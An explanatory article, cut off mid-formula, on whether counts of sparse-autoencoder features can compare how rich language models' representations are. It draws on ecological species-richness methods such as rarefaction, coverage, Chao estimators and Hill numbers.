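# Can counts of interpretable features compare how rich different models' representations are?

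## What is being counted when a model's features are counted?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list. Many of these parts respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often report how many nameable parts an SAE has, and some compare the counts across models, layers or stages of training. They infer that the model, layer or stage with the higher count represents more.

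The parts are usually called "features", a word that covers several things people count in different ways. Telling them apart requires some background on what happens inside a model and how an SAE works.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. The length of the list is the layer's dimension. The main pathway between layers has 512 dimensions in the small open model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

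Neurons, the individual numbers in the list, are poor units to count because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Most work on SAEs therefore starts from a different unit, the feature, which is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the activation vector. The vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

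A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks when each feature was absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength *t*, measuring along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct values. This works only if features seldom occur together, because when all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the result is identical to that of an input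 with no features.

Superposition makes features hard to count because it lets a layer represent more separate features than it has dimensions. Researchers therefore can't determine the number from the model's design and have to estimate it from the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes one number for each entry in a long list: it forms a weighted sum of the coordinates of **x**, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder holds a direction for each entry and adds up the directions of the active ones:

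$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>*(**x**) is the activation of entry *i*, **d***<sub>i</sub>* is its direction, **b** is a constant offset and *M* is the length of the list. Training adjusts the weights until the reconstruction **x̂** is close to **x** across a large sample of tokens. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activation vectors.

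Training also has to push most of the activations to zero, because when *M* is much larger than the dimension, endless combinations of entries add up to the same vector, and closeness alone would not single out a useful list. The older method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead use TopK, which keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. They point out that the penalty shrinks every activation towards zero and that its strength needs tuning to reach the desired sparsity, whereas TopK sets the sparsity directly. Another common design learns a separate threshold for each entry and zeroes any activation below it.

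The entries in the list are latents. They are part of the SAE, and researchers hope they correspond to features, which are part of the model. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, uses "latent" for the learned entry to keep the two apart. One latent may capture one feature, but several latents may also share a feature, and a latent may match nothing in the model. The training objective does not rule out these mismatches. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited latents but only one is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but it would reveal no structure.

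### The numbers that describe a dictionary

The full set of an SAE's latents is called its dictionary. The researcher chooses the number of latents, *M*, before training, and this number is called the dictionary size or width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active, and the firing rates of all the latents add up to L0. In a large dictionary, the typical latent therefore fires very rarely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an L0 below 300 for three SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33,554,432 latents. The average latent in that largest dictionary fires on fewer than one token in 110,000 (300 / 33,554,432).

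A latent is called dead if it never fires, or fires below some stated rate, on the text used for evaluation. Templeton and colleagues set the threshold at no activity in ten million tokens, and Gao and colleagues use the same threshold. The number of dead latents also depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE of about 131,000 latents, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, over ten million tokens of web text. When the text was split into passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never fired. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 1%, even with short passages. The number of live latents in the same SAE therefore ranged from roughly 111,000 to 130,000.

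Whether a latent is interpretable is a separate question, and researchers use language models to assess it because people can't check millions of latents by hand. A program first collects passages on which the latent fires. An explainer model reads a sample of them and writes a short description of what they have in common. A scorer model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. The latent's interpretability score measures how good those predictions are.

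Interpretability scores are calculated in several ways. The original score is the correlation between the scorer's predictions of how strongly a latent fires on each token and its actual activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists these scores for the first five latents of one layer, including 0.55 for a latent for the letter W, 0.19 for one for legal terms and court cases, and −0.11 for one for "actions performed by a subject or object". Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests, which take less compute. In "detection" the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the latent, and in "fuzzing" whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. Accuracies are typically fairly high. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example,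 reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. These accuracies can't be compared directly with the correlations, and neither measure has a natural threshold for a passing score.

### Four tallies with one name

A paper can therefore report any of four numbers as a model's "number of features": the dictionary size, the number of latents that fire, the number that pass an interpretability test, or the number of groups left after near-duplicates are merged. To see how these can differ, suppose a researcher runs a dictionary of twelve latents over a million tokens, scores each latent by detection accuracy, and sets the pass mark at 0.70.

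| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | text in German | 0.92 |
| 2 | 3,900 | text in German | 0.90 |
| 3 | 850 | citations of court cases | 0.88 |
| 4 | 790 | legal citations | 0.85 |
| 5 | 12,000 | "the" before a place name | 0.81 |
| 6 | 310 | DNA sequences | 0.95 |
| 7 | 61,000 | punctuation and some names | 0.56 |
| 8 | 140 | words to do with change | 0.61 |
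| 9 | 2 | none, too few examples | none |
| 10–12 | 0 | none | none |

The dictionary size is 12. Nine latents fire, and six of those pass. Latents 1 and 2 fire on nearly the same tokens, as do latents 3 and 4, so merging each pair leaves four groups: German, legal citations, place names and DNA. The researcher could report 12, 9, 6 or 4 features, depending on the definition of "feature". The smaller numbers also depend on the thresholds the researcher chooses. A pass mark of 0.60 would include latent 8, and a rule that a live latent must fire at least ten times would remove latent 9.

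Dictionary size is the most widely quoted count, perhaps because it needs no measurement. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* announced a "16 million feature autoencoder", where 16 million is the dictionary size the researchers chose. Lieberum and colleagues report more than 30 million learned features in their release, a total over more than 400 SAEs attached to different models and layers, and add that many of these features likely overlap. Shi and colleagues say explicitly that such sizes describe fitted dictionaries and are not feature counts.

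Counting only live latents can reverse the ordering given by dictionary size. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, and the largest for GPT-4 has 16 million. But 65% of the Sonnet latents were dead, against 7% for GPT-4, which leaves about 12 million live latents for Sonnet and 15 million for GPT-4. Neither ordering is evidence about the two models. Gao and colleagues, who trained the GPT-4 SAE, used two techniques to keep latents alive, and they found that up to 90% of latents died without any such measures.

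Counts of interpretable latents are usually estimated from a sample. *Group-SAE* (2024), for instance, scored 64 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. A sample of that size is reasonable for comparing average scores but rather small for estimating a count. If 48 of the 64 latents passed, the estimated share would be 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points, or about 7,000 latents either way in a dictionary of 65,536.

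Merging latents requires a rule for deciding which ones count as the same feature, and that rule is hard to write for real dictionaries. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found several for Arabic script that could be counted as one feature or several. When a character spans two tokens, one of these latents fires on the last token and another on the first. A third fires on the prefix "al-", exactly where the main latent does not.

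### From a count to a claim about richness

An SAE may find more interpretable features in model A than in model B. Concluding from this that A has the richer representation takes three steps, each of which can fail even if the other two hold.

The count treats latents as features, and there is some support for this. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, and its SAE had a latent for Arabic script whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the main Arabic-script latent from the first model. This suggests that the two SAEs were picking up something real. A good interpretability score is weaker support than it looks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against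 0.90 for fully trained ones. As Shi and colleagues note, the other weights still learned, so the result does not make latents meaningless. But it does mean that a latent can pass the test even if its direction has barely moved from its random starting value.

Even if every latent counted is a true feature, the count includes only the features the SAE found, which may be a small share of those the model has. Korznikov and colleagues measured this gap in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, in a space of 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features recovered were the most frequent ones. All four designs' reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the data, so reconstruction quality did not show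 how many features were missing. SAEs may miss even more in real models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI thinks a complete list of GPT-4's features would run to billions or even trillions. If the total were one billion, a dictionary of 16 million latents could hold less than 2% of them. A higher count for model A may therefore mean only that more effort went into finding its features, or that more of them are common enough to find.

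The last step goes from the number of features present to richness. Ecologists use "richness" in a narrow sense, to mean the number of distinct kinds present. In that sense the step is true by definition, as long as the features in both models are equally fine-grained. People who call a representation rich tend to mean more broadly that it covers more subjects, draws finer distinctions, or gives the model more information it can use. A model with a hundred features for varieties of punctuation and none for chemistry could have more features than a model that covers more subjects. A model could also have thousands of features and hardly use most of them, since, as Shi and colleagues stress, a feature that someone can describe well in words need not play any part in the model's computation.

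Ecologists have long faced a version of this problem. Suppose one team traps 4,000 beetles in a wood and sorts them into 60 species, while a second team traps 500 beetles in another wood and finds 45 species. The first team found more species, but it also caught eight times as many beetles, and a bigger catch nearly always contains more species because each additional beetle may belong to a new one. Raw species counts can't be compared directly when sampling effort differs, and the number of beetles caught is one measure of that effort. Trap placement also affects the count, since traps spread over both marsh and dry ground will catch more species than the same number of traps on one patch. So does the taxonomy, because a specialist who splits one species into three lengthens the list without finding any new beetles. Ecologists have developed ways to correct for unequal catches, including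 rarefaction, which calculates how many species the larger catch would have shown at the size of the smaller, and estimators that use the rarest species in a sample to judge how many it missed.

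## How do ecologists compare species counts after unequal sampling?

A larger sample shows more species because rare species are easy to miss. If one beetle in a hundred belongs to a certain species, a catch of 50 beetles has a 61% chance of missing it, and a catch of 500 has less than a 1% chance. But even a catch of 500 has about a 95% chance of missing a species that makes up only one beetle in ten thousand. Since most species in most places are rare, the count keeps rising long after the common ones have been found.

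In general, if species *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of a community with *S* species, the average number of species in a random sample of *m* individuals is

$$E[S_m] = \sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_i)^m\right]$$

A plot of this number against *m* is a species accumulation curve. It rises steeply at first, then flattens towards *S*. Every survey stops somewhere along the curve of its own community. Ecologists can compare two surveys at equivalent points on their curves, or they can estimate where each curve levels off. The second approach requires much more data.

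### Rarefaction

Rarefaction brings the larger catch down to the size of the smaller one. Suppose a catch holds *n* individuals, *X<sub>i</sub>* of them from species *i*, and an ecologist draws *m* of them at random without putting any back. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-X_i}{m}$ of them leave species *i* out. The ratio of the two is the chance of missing species *i*. Subtracting it from one gives the chance of including the species, and adding these chances over all the species in the catch gives the expected count:

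$$\hat{S}_m = \sum_i \left[1-\frac{\binom{n-X_i}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right]$$

This is the hypergeometric formula, the usual one for draws without replacement. For example, a catch of 100 individuals from seven species, with abundances of 50, 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, could be cut to ten individuals.

| Individuals in the catch | Chance of appearing among the ten |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 0.977 |
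| 10 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

The chances add up to about 3.5, so a team that had stopped at ten individuals would probably have found three or four species. Dividing the seven species by ten would give 0.7, but any ten individuals include at least one species. Species counts don't grow in proportion to the catch, so a ratio such as "species per hundred individuals" doesn't correct for sampling effort.

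Rarefaction needs no guess about species that nobody has caught. Its cost is that the smallest sample sets the level for the whole comparison.

### Coverage

Ecologists can compare species counts from samples with equal numbers of individuals or from samples that are equally complete. They measure completeness by coverage, the share of all individuals in the community that belong to species already in the sample. If coverage is 90%, the next individual sampled has a 10% chance of belonging to a new species.

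The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it during the Second World War as part of their codebreaking. It uses only the sample size *n* and the number of singletons, *f*<sub>1</sub>:

$$\hat{C} = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, retell Good's intuitive argument for it. If one more individual is added to the sample, it is a random member of the enlarged sample of *n* + 1, because the order of capture doesn't matter. It belongs to a new species exactly when it is a singleton in the enlarged sample, so the chance of a new species is the number of singletons in that sample divided by *n* + 1. The original sample's *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is a close approximation. The seven-species catch has two singletons among 100 individuals, so its estimated coverage is 1 − 2/100, or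 98%.

Ecologists can estimate from a sample how much of the community it has missed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that the expected missing share depends almost entirely on how many species appear once, twice and so on in the sample. The influence of everything else about the community shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The estimate's typical error falls with the square root of the sample size, however many species there are. This is possible because coverage measures the share of individuals that belong to sampled species. The missing 2% could consist of two species or two thousand, and the coverage would be the same.

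### Equal size or equal coverage?

Anne Chao and Lou Jost argue for comparing samples at equal coverage, because a sample large enough to include most of the species in a species-poor community may include only a small fraction of those in a rich one. For example, if one wood has ten equally common beetle species and another has twenty, a sample of ten beetles from each will contain on average 6.5 species in the first wood and 8.0 in the second. The second wood has twice as many species, but its sample contains only 23% more on average.

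The species in a sample of ten beetles cover 65% of the individuals in the first wood but only 40% in the second. Reaching 65% in the second wood takes between 20 and 21 beetles, and a sample of that size contains about 13 species, twice the count from the first wood. Under what ecologists call the replication principle, a community made up of two equally diverse parts with no species in common should be twice as diverse as either part. Species counts follow this principle when samples have equal coverage, but not when they have equal size.

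The choice can matter a great deal. In *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, Chao and Jost (2012) reanalysed data on beetles that Daniel Janzen had swept from foliage at two sites in Osa, Costa Rica. The old-growth site yielded 112 species from 237 beetles, and the second-growth site yielded 140 species from 976 beetles.

| Basis of comparison | Old growth | Second growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
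| Raw counts | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal size (237 beetles) | 112 | 70 | 1.60 |
| Equal coverage (65%) | 112 | 31 | 3.58 |

In the raw counts, the second-growth site has more species. After rarefaction to equal sample size, the old-growth site has more, and its lead more than doubles when the samples are compared at equal coverage, the share of individuals at a site that belong to the species sampled. Of the 112 old-growth species, 84 were singletons, meaning only one individual was caught, so coverage there was only about 65%. At the second-growth site, a sample of 56 beetles reached the same coverage.

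Both ratios depend on the sample size or coverage at which the sites are compared. At ten beetles each, both sites show 8.7 species, while at 100 beetles the ratio is 1.32. The coverage-based ratio rises from 2.56 at 55% coverage to 3.58 at 65%. Publishing the whole curve is therefore better than publishing a single number. The choice of method matters less when both samples are nearly complete. Chao and Jost also compared bird surveys of a woodland plot with 69 species and a heath plot with 40, both with coverage above 99.5%. The woodland was 1.55 times as rich at equal sample size and 1.73 times as rich at equal coverage.

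Palaeontologists face the same problem with fossils, and Alroy independently developed a method that *Persistent body size bias in the fossil record* describes as essentially equivalent to Chao and Jost's. *On species richness and rarefaction* treats equal size and equal coverage as measures of different characteristics of richness. Ecologists can use equal size to compare how many species the same amount of catching would turn up, and equal coverage to compare how many species make up the same share of each community.

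### Estimating the species nobody caught

Ecologists often want the total number of species, including those missing from the sample. The common species are certain to be in the sample already, so nearly all the evidence about the missing ones comes from species that only just made it in. The best-known estimator, Chao1, uses the number of singletons and the number of doubletons, *f*<sub>2</sub>, which are species seen exactly twice:

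$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao1}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

*S*<sub>obs</sub> is the number of species observed, and the second term estimates how many species are missing from the sample. When there are no doubletons, ecologists replace that term with *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub> − 1)/2. For the seven-species catch, this adds one species, for a total of eight.

The formula follows from a short argument. Let λ<sub>*i*</sub> be the average number of individuals of species *i* in samples of this size. If captures are independent and each species is a small part of the whole, the chances of seeing the species zero, one and two times are roughly *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, λ*e*<sup>−λ</sup> and λ²*e*<sup>−λ</sup>/2. Adding these up over all species gives the expected values of *f*<sub>0</sub> (the number of missed species), *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a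 general result about sums of products, then says that

$$\left(\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\right)\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}\right)$$

In terms of expected counts, this means *f*<sub>1</sub>² ≤ *f*<sub>0</sub> × 2*f*<sub>2</sub>, so *f*<sub>0</sub> is at least *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>). The two sides are equal if all species are equally common. Otherwise Chao1 tends to underestimate the true total, and the formula alone does not show by how much.

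Chao2 applies the same idea when researchers record only whether each species is present in each of *T* sampling units, such as traps, nets or plots. It replaces singletons with species found in exactly one unit (*Q*<sub>1</sub>) and doubletons with species found in exactly two (*Q*<sub>2</sub>):

$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao2}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

If ten traps catch 30 species, with 12 found in only one trap and 6 in exactly two, Chao2 gives 30 + 0.9 × 144/12, or about 41. Chao derived this version in 1987 for capture–recapture studies, which estimate the size of an animal population from repeated trapping. Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that presence records suit organisms whose individuals are hard to define or count, such as clonal plants, microbes and animals in herds.

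Now compare two samples with both coverage and Chao1.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | 200 |
| Species observed | 120 | 80 |
| Singletons | 40 | 40 |
| Doubletons | 20 | 10 |
| Estimated coverage | 96% | 80% |
| Chao1 | 160 | 160 |

A has 40 more species than B in the raw counts, but much of that lead comes from A's larger sample. Removing one random individual from A loses a species whenever that individual is a singleton, which happens 4% of the time. The loss per individual grows as the sample shrinks, because the accumulation curve is steeper at smaller sample sizes. Cutting A from 1,000 individuals to 200 therefore removes, on average, at least 800 × 0.04 = 32 species and leaves at most 88, compared with B's 80. The true figure could be well below 88. An ecologist would need A's full list of abundances to calculate it, or to cut A to 80% coverage, the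 level B has reached.

Chao1 estimates a lower bound, so the tie means only that each community probably has at least about 160 species. One could have 165 and the other 1,000.

### Why Chao1 cannot rank communities

Lower bounds could still rank communities correctly if they all fell short by the same proportion, but the shortfall depends on how uneven the abundances are. Suppose community X has 200 species that each appear once on average in a sample of the chosen size. Community Y has 150 such species and another 1,000 that each appear only 0.01 times on average. Putting the expected counts into the Chao1 formula gives 200 for X and about 181 for Y, so X ranks first even though Y has 1,150 species.

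Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) found the same pattern when they tested richness estimators on nine simulated communities in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Each community had 10,000 species and 100,000 individuals, but the mix of rare and common species differed. They sampled between 1% and 90% of the individuals, drawing 20 samples at each size. Chao1 did well when the species were equally common or only moderately uneven in abundance, but it tended to underestimate richness in communities with many rare species, severely so in small samples. In one mixed community, it overestimated the total once the sample held more than 40% of the individuals. Chao1's lower bound holds for averages in large samples from a very large population, so a single estimate can exceed the true count.

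Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give a small example in which the coverage estimate is accurate and Chao1 is not. They asked a language model the same question about oil producers fifteen times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. Based on the three singletons, an estimated 3/15, or 20%, of the model's answers would fall outside those six meanings. The true share in their set-up was 21%, made up of 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each. Chao1 estimates the number of unseen meanings as 3²/(2 × 2), or 2.25, instead of 21.

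A better formula could not remove this difficulty entirely. If a community gained a million new species that together made up one in every 100,000 individuals, a random sample of 1,000 individuals would have a 99% chance of containing none of them. No calculation on the sample could therefore reliably tell the enlarged community from the original. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) makes the same point about microbes, where many different community structures fit a single sample equally well. To estimate the total number of species, an ecologist has to assume a limit on the number of very rare ones, for example by assuming that abundances follow a particular curve or that no species falls below some minimum share. The ecologist can't use the sample to test such an assumption for species too rare to appear in it.

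### How far can extrapolation go?

A more modest goal is to predict how many new species a somewhat larger sample would show. In 1956 Good and Toulmin derived a formula for this. If the additional sample is *t* times the size of the existing one, the expected number of new species is

$$\hat{U}(t) = f_1t - f_2t^2 + f_3t^3 - f_4t^4 + \cdots$$

where *f<sub>k</sub>* is the number of species seen exactly *k* times. For *t* up to 1, which means doubling the sample at most, the formula works well. Beyond that, the powers of *t* explode. At *t* = 2, a species seen ten times enters the sum with a weight of 1,024, so a chance difference of one such species shifts the prediction by more than a thousand.

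Statisticians can stabilize the series by shrinking its later terms. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, proved that this smoothing allows accurate predictions for values of *t* up to a multiple of log *n*, and that no method can go further in general. Because the logarithm grows slowly, increasing the sample from a thousand individuals to a million only doubles the range of *t* over which predictions are accurate.

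Accuracy also falls as *t* grows within that range. According to *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), when *t* exceeds 1, the smallest achievable squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/(*t*+1)</sup>. Multiplying the amount of data by 100 reduces the squared error to about a hundredth of its original value when *t* = 1, a tenth when *t* = 3, and only two-fifths when *t* = 9.

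The usual advice in ecology is stricter still. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, recommend extending richness curves to no more than double or triple the original sample. Their extrapolated curve approaches an estimated total, usually Chao1, so any error in that estimate affects the curve too. For sample B, the formula predicts about 111 species at 400 individuals and about 149 at 1,000, which would put B well ahead of A's 120. But 1,000 individuals is five times the sample size, so an ecologist shouldn't rank the two communities on that prediction. Some newer methods can extrapolate further when the size of the whole population is known. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, the programs PreSeq and RichnEst gave accurate totals for samples up to ten times larger than the observed one.

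### Hill numbers

Much of the trouble with richness comes from giving every species the same weight, whether it makes up half the community or a millionth of it. Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, give ecologists control over that weight through a parameter *q*:

$${}^{q}D = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At *q* = 0 every species contributes 1 to the sum, so the result is richness. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but its limit there is exp(−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*), the exponential of Shannon entropy. This limit weights species in proportion to their abundance. At *q* = 2 the formula becomes 1/Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*², the inverse of Simpson's index, and the dominant species largely determine the result.

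Richness, Shannon diversity and Simpson diversity are all effective numbers, so a value of 4 means that the community is as diverse as one with four equally common species. A sample with abundances of 50, 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 has a richness of 7, a Shannon diversity of 3.6 and a Simpson diversity of 2.8. If 200 species instead shared the 2% of individuals that belonged to the two rarest, richness would rise from 7 to 205, Shannon diversity would rise only from 3.6 to 4.0, and Simpson diversity would stay at 2.8.

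Measures that depend less on rare species also depend less on sampling effort. Chao and colleagues found that they could estimate a whole community's Shannon and Simpson diversities with little bias, but could only estimate a lower bound for its richness. The Shannon and Simpson measures don't correct the richness estimate, because they measure something else and give less weight to rare species, which matters to a researcher who cares about those species. Chao and colleagues recommend reporting all three numbers. If one community has higher diversity at every order *q*, it is more diverse in a clear sense, but if the ranking changes with *q*, the answer depends on how much rare species should matter. Later extensions of Hill numbers also account for how similar the species are.

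### The dispute over rarefying

Since 2014 microbiologists have argued over whether to use rarefaction. They identify bacteria by sequencing DNA, and the number of sequences, or reads, can differ a hundredfold between samples for purely technical reasons. To correct for this, they commonly picked a minimum number of reads, discarded every sample with fewer, and randomly removed reads from the others until each had that number.

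McMurdie and Holmes (2014), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, called this procedure "rarefying" and judged it statistically inadmissible because it throws away valid data. They tested it in two simulations built from real bacterial counts. In the first, they mixed ocean and faecal communities in varying proportions, generated 40 samples of each type and checked whether a clustering program could separate them. Rarefying made the clustering less accurate. In the second, they raised the abundance of randomly chosen bacteria in one group of samples and checked whether statistical tests detected the change. Tests on rarefied counts missed more of the real changes and reported more false ones than methods that modelled the variation in the full counts.

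Patrick Schloss, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, reran the first simulation and listed 11 problems with its design in *Waste not, want not* (Schloss, 2023). When rarefying, McMurdie and Holmes discarded the smallest 15% of samples and scored each discarded sample as an error, while the competing methods kept all of theirs. They ran each condition only five times. They also subsampled each sample only once, whereas traditional rarefaction repeats the random subsampling many times and averages the results, so it eventually uses nearly all the data. Schloss ran 100 replicates per condition and found that repeated rarefaction gave steadier results than a single subsample. In his full reanalysis, repeated rarefaction was the most robust way to control for uneven sequencing.

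The follow-up study, *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort* (Schloss, 2024), bears more directly on species counts. It used data from 12 environments, including soil, seawater and human samples, to simulate communities that were identical within each environment and differed only in the number of reads. A sound method should therefore find no relation between reads and richness. Rarefaction passed this test in every environment. A method that combines rarefaction with short extrapolation came close, while raw counts and estimators of total richness failed. Schloss then split the samples into the half with the fewest reads and the half with the most. Only rarefaction consistently kept false detections of a difference between the groups at the intended rate of 5%. When he removed 3% of the species from one group, rarefaction was also the most likely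 to detect the loss.

In *Rarefaction is better than robust Aitchison PCA*, Schloss (September 2026) tested a rival to rarefaction that compares communities by the logarithms of abundance ratios. He reran the benchmark its developers had published and found mismatches between their code and their description of it. He then rewrote the simulation and made the task harder by letting only 12 of 10,000 kinds of bacteria differ between the groups. Robust Aitchison PCA had practically no power to detect the difference, even with 10,000 reads per sample.

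The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. McMurdie and Holmes mainly wanted to find which bacteria differ between groups, and they accepted that repeated resampling can be justified for estimating richness in some settings. Schloss's 2023 and 2024 results support rarefaction for comparing richness, while the 2026 study concerns differences in composition and adds little about richness. A review, *Statistical normalization methods in microbiome data with application to microbiome cancer research*, finds no consensus on rarefying in general but recommends rarefaction for diversity analysis, especially when the number of reads correlates with the property under study.

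Schloss's false-alarm tests compared identical communities, for which equal sample size and equal coverage are equivalent. The tests show that rarefaction to equal size rarely produces a false difference, but not that it correctly measures how large a real difference is, which is what Chao and Jost dispute.

### What the methods assume

None of these corrections can make up for samples that differ in something other than effort. Four assumptions matter most:

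- Both teams use the same taxonomy, and each individual belongs to exactly one species. The formulas take the species labels as given.
- The sampling methods are comparable. A lamp attracts moths and a pit in the ground catches beetles, and no adjustment for the number of insects will make the two catches equivalent.
- Individuals enter the sample at random and independently of one another. Real organisms cluster, and a hundred ants from one nest carry much less information than a hundred ants from all over a forest. Colwell, Chao and colleagues (2012), in *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction*, found that treating whole traps or plots as the sampling units generally gives lower rarefied richness than treating individuals as independent, because species are rarely spread evenly in space.
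- Identifications are correct, above all for the rarest species. A single mistake can create a singleton, as sequencing errors often do in microbial data, and Chao1 squares the number of singletons. If ten of sample B's 40 singletons were misidentified members of its common species, its estimated total would fall from 160 to 115.

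## Which parts of the ecological method apply to a dictionary?

Running an SAE over a collection of text produces records much like an ecologist's trapping records. Each document activates some latents and leaves the rest silent, just as each trap catches some species and misses others. Most of the ecological terms have a counterpart:

| In the field | In an SAE |
|---|---|
| Species | Latent |
| Sampling unit, such as a trap or plot | Document, or a single token |
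| Species present in a trap | Latents that fire at least once in a document |
| Species found in only one trap | Latents that fire in only one document |
| Observed richness | Number of latents that have fired so far |
| Identification guide | The trained dictionary |

Nothing in a dictionary corresponds well to an individual beetle, because a beetle belongs to one species, whereas a token activates many latents at once. The Llama 3.3 70B SAE in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* has an L0 of 121, so a token resembles a trap holding 121 species. Formulas that use presence records, such as Chao2, therefore fit these data, but formulas that count individuals, such as Chao1, don't.

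Researchers already keep records of this kind. The same project takes each latent's highest activation in a document, which gives one record per document. *Less is Enough* (2026) compares an original dataset with a generated one by listing, for each, the latents that pass a fixed activation threshold on at least one sample.

Identification is easier than in most surveys because every latent in a dictionary has its own number. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has to decide which pieces of text sampled from language models mean the same thing before it can apply the Good–Turing estimate. Grouping them by shared words leaves paraphrases separate, which inflates the number of singletons. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also groups language models' claims by meaning, then cuts each model's sample to the lowest coverage any model reached. No published study appears to have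 applied Good–Turing, Chao2 or rarefaction to SAE latents, so the worked figures that follow are illustrations.

### How many latents would the next document add?

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) adapts Good–Turing to data in which one observation can have many "features". A feature here is anything an observation either has or lacks, such as a genetic variant in a genome. An SAE's latents are features in this sense.

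Their starting point is the Bernoulli product model. Latent *j* fires in any given document with a fixed but unknown probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, independently of the other latents and the other documents. If *X<sub>n,j</sub>* is the number of documents, out of *n*, in which latent *j* has fired, the quantity to estimate is

$$M_n = \sum_{j} p_j\,\mathbb{I}\{X_{n,j}=0\}$$

The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 for latents that have not fired yet and 0 for the rest, so *M<sub>n</sub>* is the number of new latents that one more document would activate on average. The estimator is

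$$\hat{M}_n = \frac{K_{n,1}}{n}$$

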